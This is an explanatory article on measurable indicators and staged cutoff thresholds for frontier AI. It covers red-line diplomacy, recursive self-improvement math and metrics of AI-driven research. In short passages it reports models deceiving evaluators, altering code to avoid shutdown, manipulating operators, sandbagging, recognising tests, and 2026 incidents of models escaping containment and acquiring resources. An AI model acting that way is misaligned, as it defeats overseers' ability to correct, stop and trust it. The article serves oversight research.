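# Measurable indicators and staged cutoff thresholds for advanced AI systems

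## What a staged cutoff threshold is

A staged cutoff threshold is a rule for restricting an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it becomes too dangerous to restrict. Whoever writes the rule chooses a measurable property of the system, sets one or more levels of it in advance, and assigns an action to each level. The actions grow more severe as the levels rise, from closer review, to limits on what the system may do or who may use it, to isolation from outside networks, and finally to shutdown. These rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models.

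Fixing the levels in advance matters because the people who receive an alarming test result are rarely well placed to judge it. By then they have spent the money on the model, a competitor may be weeks behind, and they can usually interpret the result in a way that requires no action. An earlier commitment makes part of the decision for them and saves time they would otherwise spend arguing.

An indicator is a quantity that people can measure repeatedly as evidence of how dangerous a system is becoming. Three indicators bear most directly on catastrophic risk: how far AI systems improve themselves or their successors, how far they can act on the world outside their own computers, and how deeply critical infrastructure (electricity, water, payments, hospitals, communications) depends on them. *Pre-Critical Recursive Cutoff* proposes combining all three into a single staged boundary.

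### The five parts of a threshold

American stock exchanges have used a staged cutoff for decades. They adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and the current version is based on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all the exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. The 7% threshold triggered a halt on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

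The indicator in this system is the percentage fall of the index, and the levels are 7, 13 and 20%. The measurement procedure compares the live index with a fixed reference, the previous close, throughout the trading day. The action due is a halt of a stated length, except that the two lower levels don't trigger a halt late in the afternoon, when the market is about to close. The fifth part is the person or body that decides. The exchanges wrote the rule with the federal regulator's approval and left themselves almost nothing to decide on the day, and the companies whose shares are falling have no say.

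An AI threshold has the same five parts, but they are usually less precisely defined. For example, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, if a model's ability to attack computer systems reaches a level termed "critical", OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate to that level. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments, cite this as a red line that a company has begun to put into practice. The indicator and the action are clear enough, but the level is a verbal description of what the model could do, so two careful people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model fits it. The company also chooses the tests and makes the decision. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three civil-society groups complain that companies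 "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Those verbs correspond to three of the five parts, namely the level, the measurement procedure and the deciding body.

Other proposals leave parts out. The organisers of the Global Call give an example of a possible red line: a ban on AI systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This includes an indicator and an action, but it doesn't specify how much improvement is significant or how to measure it, so nobody can yet tell whether a given system breaks the rule. The organisers acknowledge this and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

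Unlike a stock index, which always has a value, an AI evaluation can be inconclusive, so the rule needs a default for that case. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), puts the burden on the developer to show convincingly that its system will not cross the line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. An unclear result is then a reason to restrict. If a rule doesn't specify a default, development continues after an unclear result. The choice of default may matter more than the exact level of the threshold, since unclear results are common.

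### Capability, propensity and exposure

Indicators also differ in what they measure. Some measure a system's capability, meaning what it can do when pushed to succeed at a task. For example, testers might give a model a practice network to break into and record how far it gets. A model that breaks in has the capability, but one that fails may have it too. It might have succeeded with better tools or instructions, or it may have been sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on a test.

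Propensity is what a system tends to do without being asked. The *Q&A* on loss of control from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes models in research settings that deceived evaluators, altered code to avoid shutdown or manipulated operators. It adds that some such behaviour also appears in commercial products, where people often dismiss it as a glitch. Testers express propensity as a rate, such as the number of incidents per thousand runs, and the rate holds only for situations like the ones they tried. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that frontier models had shown the ability to recognise tests, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On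 AI*.

Exposure is the accounts, machines and money a system can reach, and the people and services that rely on it. No test of the model will reveal this, so someone has to draw up an inventory. The firms that use the model hold much of the information needed, and the developer can't see it.

Serious harm usually requires some combination of these. A model that could break into a power company's network can't do so from a computer with no outside connection. A malicious user can supply the harmful intention that a well-behaved model lacks. A fairly weak system with no bad tendencies can still do great damage if enough hospitals depend on it and it fails at all of them at the same time.

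Self-improvement is mainly a capability, but it depends on both the system and its laboratory. A model that writes excellent training code speeds up research only if the laboratory has chips to run the experiments and staff who let the model run them, so the same model might give a high reading at one company and a low one at another. External actuation, the capacity to change things outside the system's own computing environment, combines capability with exposure. Hiring a contractor to move a machine requires both the skill to arrange it and a bank account, so a developer can lower the reading by closing the account, without changing the model. Infrastructure integration is almost entirely a matter of exposure. It can rise because more utilities sign contracts, even if no model changes.

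None of these three indicators measures propensity, so a cutoff built on them would restrict a well-behaved system along with a treacherous one. That is a real drawback, but leaving out propensity also has an advantage, because propensity tests are the easiest for a model to spoil if it detects that it is being tested.

"Self-improvement" covers two different processes. In self-modification, a system changes its own code, tools or weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds). An agent that rewrites its own instruction file has modified itself, though the change may make it worse and lead to nothing further. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. This can happen without any system altering itself, for example when a model writes the training code for its successor and people run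 it. An access log can reveal self-modification, but detecting recursive self-improvement requires some measure of how much AI contributes to a laboratory's research. The self-improvement thresholds in company frameworks are mostly about the recursive process.

The distinction exposes a gap in the red line on systems that improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". If a laboratory's staff approve every training run, recursive self-improvement could advance far without crossing that line. The organisers seem to have changed their position on this point. In the September 2026 statement, they and AI Safety Connect ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement itself until it can be done safely, and to turn the companies' separate limits into a common threshold that independent parties verify.

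### Acting before the point of no return

Cutoffs are based on a threat model in which an AI system can reach a point after which it can no longer be stopped, so a cutoff is useful only before then. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (Institute for Security and Technology, February 2026), describes loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results.

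All three indicators can make a system harder to shut down in time. Faster self-improvement leaves less time to notice trouble. Greater reach gives a system ways to evade a shutdown, such as running copies on computers its developer does not control. With deep integration, people may still be able to shut the system down, but doing so would also shut down services that depend on it, such as hospitals.

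RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control less strictly, as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under this definition, oversight can recover after it fails, so responding after a loss of control may still be useful. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts incidents into three classes of severity and plans for containment, neutralising the threat and making infrastructure more resilient. He also observes that few others have written about this kind of response. The lack of detailed plans is a reason to care about early cutoffs.

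The "point" is probably a simplification. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, analyse loss of control as a matter of degree, and staff at the Institute for Security and Technology stress in their *Q&A* that it happens incrementally: a model might first withhold information, later actively mislead people, and later still act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. A gradual loss of control gives warning, which makes stages useful, but it provides no clear boundary to measure back from, so designers still have to use judgement to place the top threshold.

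The timing of an indicator also matters. A leading indicator changes before the danger arrives, while a lagging indicator changes only once the danger has begun. The stock market's circuit breaker uses a lagging indicator, a 7% fall in the index, so investors have already lost money when it trips. This is tolerable because the market survives the halt and reopens. Where the harm cannot be undone, a lagging indicator triggers the cutoff too late. Leading indicators, however, are indirect. A high score on a hacking test shows that a break-in has become possible but is only weak evidence that one will occur, so a threshold based on the score will sometimes stop systems that would have done no harm.

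The same event can be a lagging indicator of one danger and a leading indicator of another. In the summer of 2026, frontier models in several separate incidents broke through the boundaries meant to contain them and acted against real systems without authorisation. These incidents had already harmed the systems' owners, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats them as warnings of something larger. It uses indications and warning, a method from the intelligence services in which analysts list in advance the signs that would precede an event, then watch for them. It reports that several of these signs appeared together, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. It leaves open whether the leading laboratories had crossed a shared capability threshold, which no one could have determined because no common threshold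 existed.

### From tripwires to red lines

The idea predates the systems it now applies to. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "tripwires", mechanisms that would run diagnostic tests on an AI system, perhaps without its knowledge, and shut it down if they found any sign of danger. A tripwire was an engineering device inside one project. The Universal Guidelines for AI, which a coalition of experts and civil-society groups endorsed in 2018, made shutdown a duty for institutions, which must terminate any system they can no longer keep under meaningful human control.

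Developers began writing their own thresholds in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. (Anthropic and OpenAI both later paused some training in 2026.) At the AI summit in Seoul, also in May 2024, leading companies promised governments that they would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, but each company could choose its own. Legislators have since taken an interest, and Stix and colleagues list California's Senate Bill 53, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the texts that address loss of control.

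The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, was an attempt to replace these separate limits with a shared set. It uses "red line" to mean a prohibition without exceptions, which makes each red line a threshold with a single stage. By mid-2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. Some of the organisers' examples restrict how people use AI, such as a ban on giving it authority over nuclear launches. Others restrict the systems themselves, such as a ban on developing any system that people could not immediately terminate after losing control of it.

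To meet the deadline, the organisers proposed that states endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN dialogue in Geneva define them in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would open them. In their own account of progress up to mid-2026, the organisers mention six workshops in five countries, where the same six areas of risk kept coming up, including loss of control, but no red line that governments had adopted as a result. The Geneva meeting took place, and the next in the series is due in May 2027, after the deadline.

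Political support grew quickly in the autumn. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a joint appeal for control of frontier models. By then 22 leaders had endorsed it, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). The endorsing leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that would convene governments whenever an AI system crossed defined capability thresholds. Their proposal includes an action and a body to take it, but they named no thresholds. President Donald Trump, whose country is home to most of the leading developers, had just dismissed the idea that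 AI might destroy humanity as "a HOAX" (Boston 25 News, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*).

Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and six countries signed the Paris Call of 9 November, in which the developers agreed to admit qualified independent evaluators and to set up mechanisms for interrupting their models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The signatories did not agree on a common limit at which anyone would have to use those mechanisms. Google and Meta did not sign, and CeSIA, the French centre that helps run the Global Call, said the text lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). By late November, the French president counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety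 Framework*.

The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking states to begin discussions on a common framework for AI risk at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He gave them a year to develop it, until late 2027, but he leaves office this December. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council the next day that cooperation would have to produce common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and agreement on the safeguards needed.

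## When self-improvement begins to amplify itself

One natural place to set a threshold for self-improvement is the point at which an improvement in AI speeds up later AI research by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Past that point small gains grow, whereas before it AI still makes research faster but the effect of any single gain fades. Researchers have looked for this point in experiments on single programs and in mathematical models of whole laboratories.

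### Agents that rewrite their own code

The smallest self-improvement loop is an agent that edits its own program and keeps the edits that raise a test score. An agent here is a language model plus code, often called a scaffold, that lets the model open files, run commands and check its work. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the rewrites instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

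The experiment began with one simple agent, which had a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each cycle, a program picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The program then tested the new version on programming problems and archived it if it could still edit code. After 80 cycles and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

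Most of the useful changes were ones a good programmer might have made, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19% and the evolved one scored 59.5%. However, the model's weights stayed fixed throughout the run, and the agents couldn't change the rules for adding versions to the archive and choosing parents from it.

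Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) ran a shorter experiment with an agent called SICA, described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. The best version so far, judged half on accuracy and a quarter each on cost and speed, always wrote the next one. Over 15 cycles, costing about $7,000, SICA's accuracy on 50 SWE-bench problems rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, again with the model's weights fixed. Some of this gain came from working faster. The agents had five minutes per problem, and Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that this limit probably lowered the early scores.

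An overseer can log three things in a loop like this: the number of cycles completed, the gain per cycle, and the share of changes that took effect without a person's approval. The gain per cycle is noisy. SICA scored 44% in cycle 12, 27% in cycle 13 and 53% in cycle 14, and with only 50 problems, the standard error of each score is up to about 7 points. The best score so far is a steadier guide. It rose by 5 points in cycle 3, 16 in cycle 4, 9 in cycle 9 and 6 in cycle 14. The gains became smaller and further apart after cycle 4, though four gains are weak evidence of a trend.

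The share of unapproved changes was effectively 100% in both experiments, because the programs kept or discarded versions automatically. People could inspect the record, but no change required their approval. This was acceptable because the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits (sandboxes) and could alter only their own scaffolds. The same share would be alarming in an agent that could alter the training code of a laboratory's next model. A threshold on this share therefore has to specify what the agent can change.

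There are several reasons to expect such gains to level off. A scaffold helps a model use its abilities, but adds little where the model already does well alone. When Robeyns and colleagues tried SICA on hard mathematics and science questions, it barely improved. One of its models scored 87% and 79% on the two tests unaided, while the whole system averaged 76%, and they suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own. Stronger models also leave less for a scaffold to fix. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists an agent that writes its own tools as it works. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, a far smaller gain than the two earlier agents made from their low starting points. Finally, an agent that keeps improving against a fixed test eventually has nothing more to learn from it.

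Self-editing seems to matter while the gains last. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the changes, instead of letting better versions take over, progress tapered off quickly. Newer systems have loosened some of the restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes agents that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a score of 78.3% on a 60-problem version of SWE-bench. It also mentions a system that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for an agent to improve its score without improving its work.

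A change can also lower an agent's score at first but lead to better versions later. Two ancestors of the best agent in the 80-cycle run did worse than their parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Applying the same idea to a laboratory gives a more general measure.

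### The recursive reproduction number

In the larger loop, a laboratory's models help build its next models, including their weights. People disagree about when to call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that "we are not there yet". A research note from METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, points out that others use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research.

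Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes self-improvement as a loop that includes researchers, computers and test procedures as well as models. He asks whether a gain that enters the loop comes back larger or smaller, and leaves aside the question of autonomy. The measure resembles a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects.

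Let x stand for a laboratory's research capability. Burtsev defines it through the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps in x are equal percentage falls in cost. Four quantities then describe the loop:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in x would speed up later research if nothing got in the way.
- The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the successor. A laboratory can have high closure with many people involved, if they evaluate and adopt AI-made improvements efficiently.
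- The frontier hardening, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder as x rises.
- The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement returns as faster research.

The speed of progress is the product of three factors:

speed = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here r is the basic pace set by money, staff and computing power, f(x) falls as the remaining problems get harder, and e^Φ is the boost from AI's help. By definition, σ is the proportional rate at which f falls as x rises, and χa is the rate at which Φ grows. Ignoring the delay for a moment, a small rise of Δx therefore adds χaΔx to the speed through feedback and takes away σΔx through hardening, both as fractions of the current speed. The net change is (χa − σ)Δx, which is positive exactly when

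R = χa/σ > 1

For example, suppose a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. A rise of 0.01 in x makes later research 1.5% faster through feedback and 2% slower through hardening, so R is 0.75 and research ends up 0.5% slower. Restoring the delay doesn't change whether a gain grows or fades, only how quickly.

### A case that barely exceeds 1

Those numbers are the starting point of a scenario that Burtsev calls weakly supercritical. He sets x = 0 today and x = 1 at the limit of what current research methods can reach, and assumes f(x) = (1 − x)^β. This gives σ = β/(1 − x), so hardening becomes severe near the limit. Closure rises with capability according to χ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10x)). The reproduction number is then

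R(x) = aχ(x)(1 − x)/β

With a = 3 and β = 2, R is 0.75 at x = 0. At x = 0.2, closure has risen to 0.88 and R is about 1.06, close to its peak. By x = 0.5, closure is almost complete, but half the room for improvement is gone, so R has fallen to about 0.74. R exceeds 1 only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30.

Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level competence, at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. He sets the basic pace so that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and assumes a half-year delay. The table gives his results for different values of a. The peak values of R follow from the formula.

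| Recursive gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the weak case, AGI arrives after 12.9 years instead of 24, although R exceeds 1 for only about five of those years and is well below 1 by the time AGI arrives. This happens because feedback nearly cancels the effect of hardening, which on its own would have cut the speed of progress at x = 0.5 to a quarter of today's. The speed instead stays within about 15% of today's throughout. A chart of capability would therefore be an almost straight line, and would not show that AI's contribution had nearly halved the time to AGI.

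R = 1 is a poor candidate for the level at which AI becomes dangerous, because feedback at R = 0.75 already offsets three quarters of the hardening. It makes more sense as an early stage in a series. Whoever writes the rule should decide beforehand whether a restriction lapses if R falls below 1 again.

### Why the speed of progress is a poor guide

Burtsev also derives how fast a small gain grows once R is above 1. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. Near the boundary, the lead grows at a rate of roughly

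λ ≈ vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

where v is the current speed of progress. At x = 0.2 in the weak case, v is about 0.04 per year, σ is 2.5, R is 1.06 and τ is half a year. The rate comes to about half a per cent per year, so the lead would take more than a century to double, and R stays above 1 for only about five years. No benchmark is precise enough to detect that.

Adding staff and chips raises v and makes the lead grow faster, but no amount of either can make the lead multiply by more than R in each delay period. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the lead can at most double every six months. A longer delay slows this amplification, which is one argument for making laboratories wait before they let a new AI system do research. In this model, however, waiting doesn't bring R below 1.

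Fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1 either. The basic pace r doesn't appear in the formula for R, so a laboratory that doubles its useful research effort can move twice as fast with the same feedback. It is just as easy to miss that R has risen above 1, because a laboratory that has recently crossed the boundary looks like any other. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the feedback and the hardening separately over several generations of models.

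R can also exceed 1 for the industry as a whole even if it doesn't at any single laboratory. Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so a gain at one raises productivity at others. Burtsev represents these effects as a matrix. Each diagonal entry is a laboratory's own R, and the other entries measure how strongly gains at one laboratory carry over to another. The industry's R is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

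Two laboratories could each truthfully report that they were below the threshold while the pair was above it. If each has an R of 0.7 and passes on gains to the other with a strength of 0.4, a one-unit improvement at the first produces a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 at the second, or 1.1 in total. The next round produces 1.21.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that are each below 1 share their advances freely. They put in 20% less effort than three more secretive competitors, one of which starts at exactly 1, yet they reach AGI slightly sooner (after 9.8 years rather than 10.4) and get from there to superintelligence in 2.8 years rather than 6.1. He chose the numbers for illustration, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. This is a strong reason to measure self-improvement across the industry, which no single company can do, as well as company by company.

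### Estimates of present feedback

A group of economists has tried to put real data into a similar condition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Their measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of given ability. They work in elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

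(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The first term measures how much efficiency grows for each 1% rise in research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If x in Burtsev's model is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the whole product equals his R. Burtsev derived his condition independently and notes that the two conditions are closely related.

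Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's single score for performance across many benchmarks. The second term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

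They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. Dividing 9 by 15 gives an R of about 0.6, below the 0.75 at which Burtsev's weak case begins.

This estimate is fragile, and three corrections would each lower R. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A productivity gain for engineers is also larger than the gain for research as a whole, which also needs computing power. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same arithmetic would be only 2 to 4% per point. In addition, the survey behind the fourfold figure concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one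 that supplies the 16 points.

Other considerations raise the estimate of R. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the effect of the latest point is probably larger, because the economists find signs that the return has been increasing. The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The economists use a 2024 estimate of a threefold gain per year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Using tenfold in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the present 9%. R is more likely below 1 than above it today, but the margin is too uncertain to base a cutoff on. In the METR note, two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

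Even if R exceeded 1, the acceleration might be short, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of model-building. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A shortage of computing power for experiments could have a similar effect. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used ten years of data on four laboratories to estimate whether extra research labour can substitute for extra computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Revenue supports further acceleration, because better models bring in money that pays for more chips. The 15% calculation leaves out this second loop.

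*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025), an earlier proposal, suggests tracking capability and its rate of improvement over time instead of estimating the separate terms. The rate is plotted against capability on logarithmic scales, and the slope, p, is measured. If p stays above 1, meaning the rate keeps growing more than proportionally with capability, the paper's equations give infinite capability in finite time. If p is 1 or less, and outside resources don't keep adding to the growth, they give no such runaway. The paper proposes a response much like a staged cutoff, with escalation when the margin shrinks and automatic shutdown when the threshold is crossed.

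This test is appealing because operators already keep most of the records it needs, but it is harder to meet than Burtsev's. If capability and its rate of improvement double together, p is exactly 1 and there is no runaway, even though small gains are already amplifying on the same scale. The slope also doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of spending, since a company that buys more chips every year may improve faster and faster with no help from AI.

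The measured slope also depends on where the capability scale starts. Jafari and colleagues set capability to zero at a reference date and hold that shifting the scale leaves the qualitative conclusions unchanged. Shifting it doesn't affect whether capability really runs away, but it does change the measured slope. Suppose capability rises from 10 to 20 while the rate of improvement doubles, so that p is 1. If we add 10 points to every score, capability rises from 20 to 30 instead, and p becomes 1.7. A threshold of 1 on this slope would therefore need an agreed zero point, which the data don't provide.

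### Experiments that would supply the missing numbers

Burtsev's a, χ and σ have no direct empirical estimates. Benchmark scores can't supply them because they measure how a model performs on a test, not how much it contributes to developing the next model. The 9% figure comes closest to measuring a and χ together, but it rests on engineers' impressions of their own productivity. A randomised trial inside a laboratory would be the most useful replacement. Managers would randomly assign research projects to an older or a newer model, give every project the same staff and computing budget, and compare how much the projects in each group reduced the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. The difference, divided by the capability gap between the two models, would estimate a.

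To estimate χ, the laboratory would track whether those same improvements carry over to the next model. Many changes that help in a small experiment fail at full scale or never pass review. The laboratory would train smaller copies of the successor with and without the adopted changes to measure how much of the original gain remained.

Measuring hardening requires holding AI's help constant. A laboratory could keep one old model and, every six months, give it the same budget to improve the latest training code. If its gains shrank from one round to the next, the rate of decline relative to the capability added between rounds would estimate σ. The delay is the easiest of the four to measure, since it requires only the dates when an improvement was found and when a model containing it began to do research.

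Only the developers can run these experiments. Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of data they would like companies to release in the meantime, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each laboratory, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the division of research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models. They found almost no public data on the last of these. They also suggest a cheap survey in which research managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

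A trial would have to be large. If results vary between projects by about as much as their average, a laboratory would need around 700 projects in each group to detect a 15% difference reliably, and more than 4,000 to distinguish a 15% difference from a 9% one. No company has that many human research projects to assign at random. A company could instead run thousands of small projects with AI agents in place of people, as Cunningham and colleagues also suggest to cut costs. But the result would then apply to small, easily checked problems, where AI's help is probably greatest.

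## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Until laboratories run trials like these, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have to rely on figures that developers and outside testers already collect. Some count the work AI does inside a laboratory, some test what a model can do on research tasks, and others track how fast the laboratory's models improve. These measures can give very different results. In October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as when unaided, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, the company's models were improving at only about twice their earlier rate.

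### Work inside the laboratory

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026 Claude models wrote about 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own software.

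The share of code written by AI is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how much of the research AI does, because someone still has to decide what the code should do, check it and interpret the experiment it runs. AI probably takes over routine code first, so the remaining fifth may contain much of the difficult work. The figure is also approaching 100%, after which it can't reflect further gains in capability.

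The volume of code has no such ceiling, but it is easier to inflate. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If a model writes 300 lines where an engineer would have written 100, the count triples but no more work gets done.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure research and development rather than code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contributions. If a newer model rates them more generously than an older one did, the index rises even if the work hasn't changed. The company could check for this by having researchers grade a random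 sample without seeing the models' ratings.

The total amount of work can also change. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and cheap AI labour lets the laboratory add 35 small ones that Claude leads. Claude's share is then 26%, although people lead as much research as before. Such changes make the index hard to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that AI will take over the hardest projects about as readily as it did the first quarter of all projects.

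OpenAI measures AI's share of its research by effort. As of mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). By that measure, agents supply about three quarters of the effort. The figure presumably includes failed attempts, and it would rise if agents became cheaper to run, even if their results stayed the same.

OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By its own measurements, such tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal, for March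 2028, is an automated researcher that can set its own questions. The intern claim describes a real change in how OpenAI works, but the company chose the definition and took the measurements itself.

Staff surveys are meant to capture AI's whole effect on a person's work. METR (2026) criticised one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The 12-fold figure is weaker still, because it comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers.

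### Research tests

A test on a fixed task avoids some of these problems, since every model faces the same work. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The score is the old running time divided by the new one. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, sped the code up roughly threefold, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, sped it up more than 16-fold, according to the documents Anthropic published with the two models.

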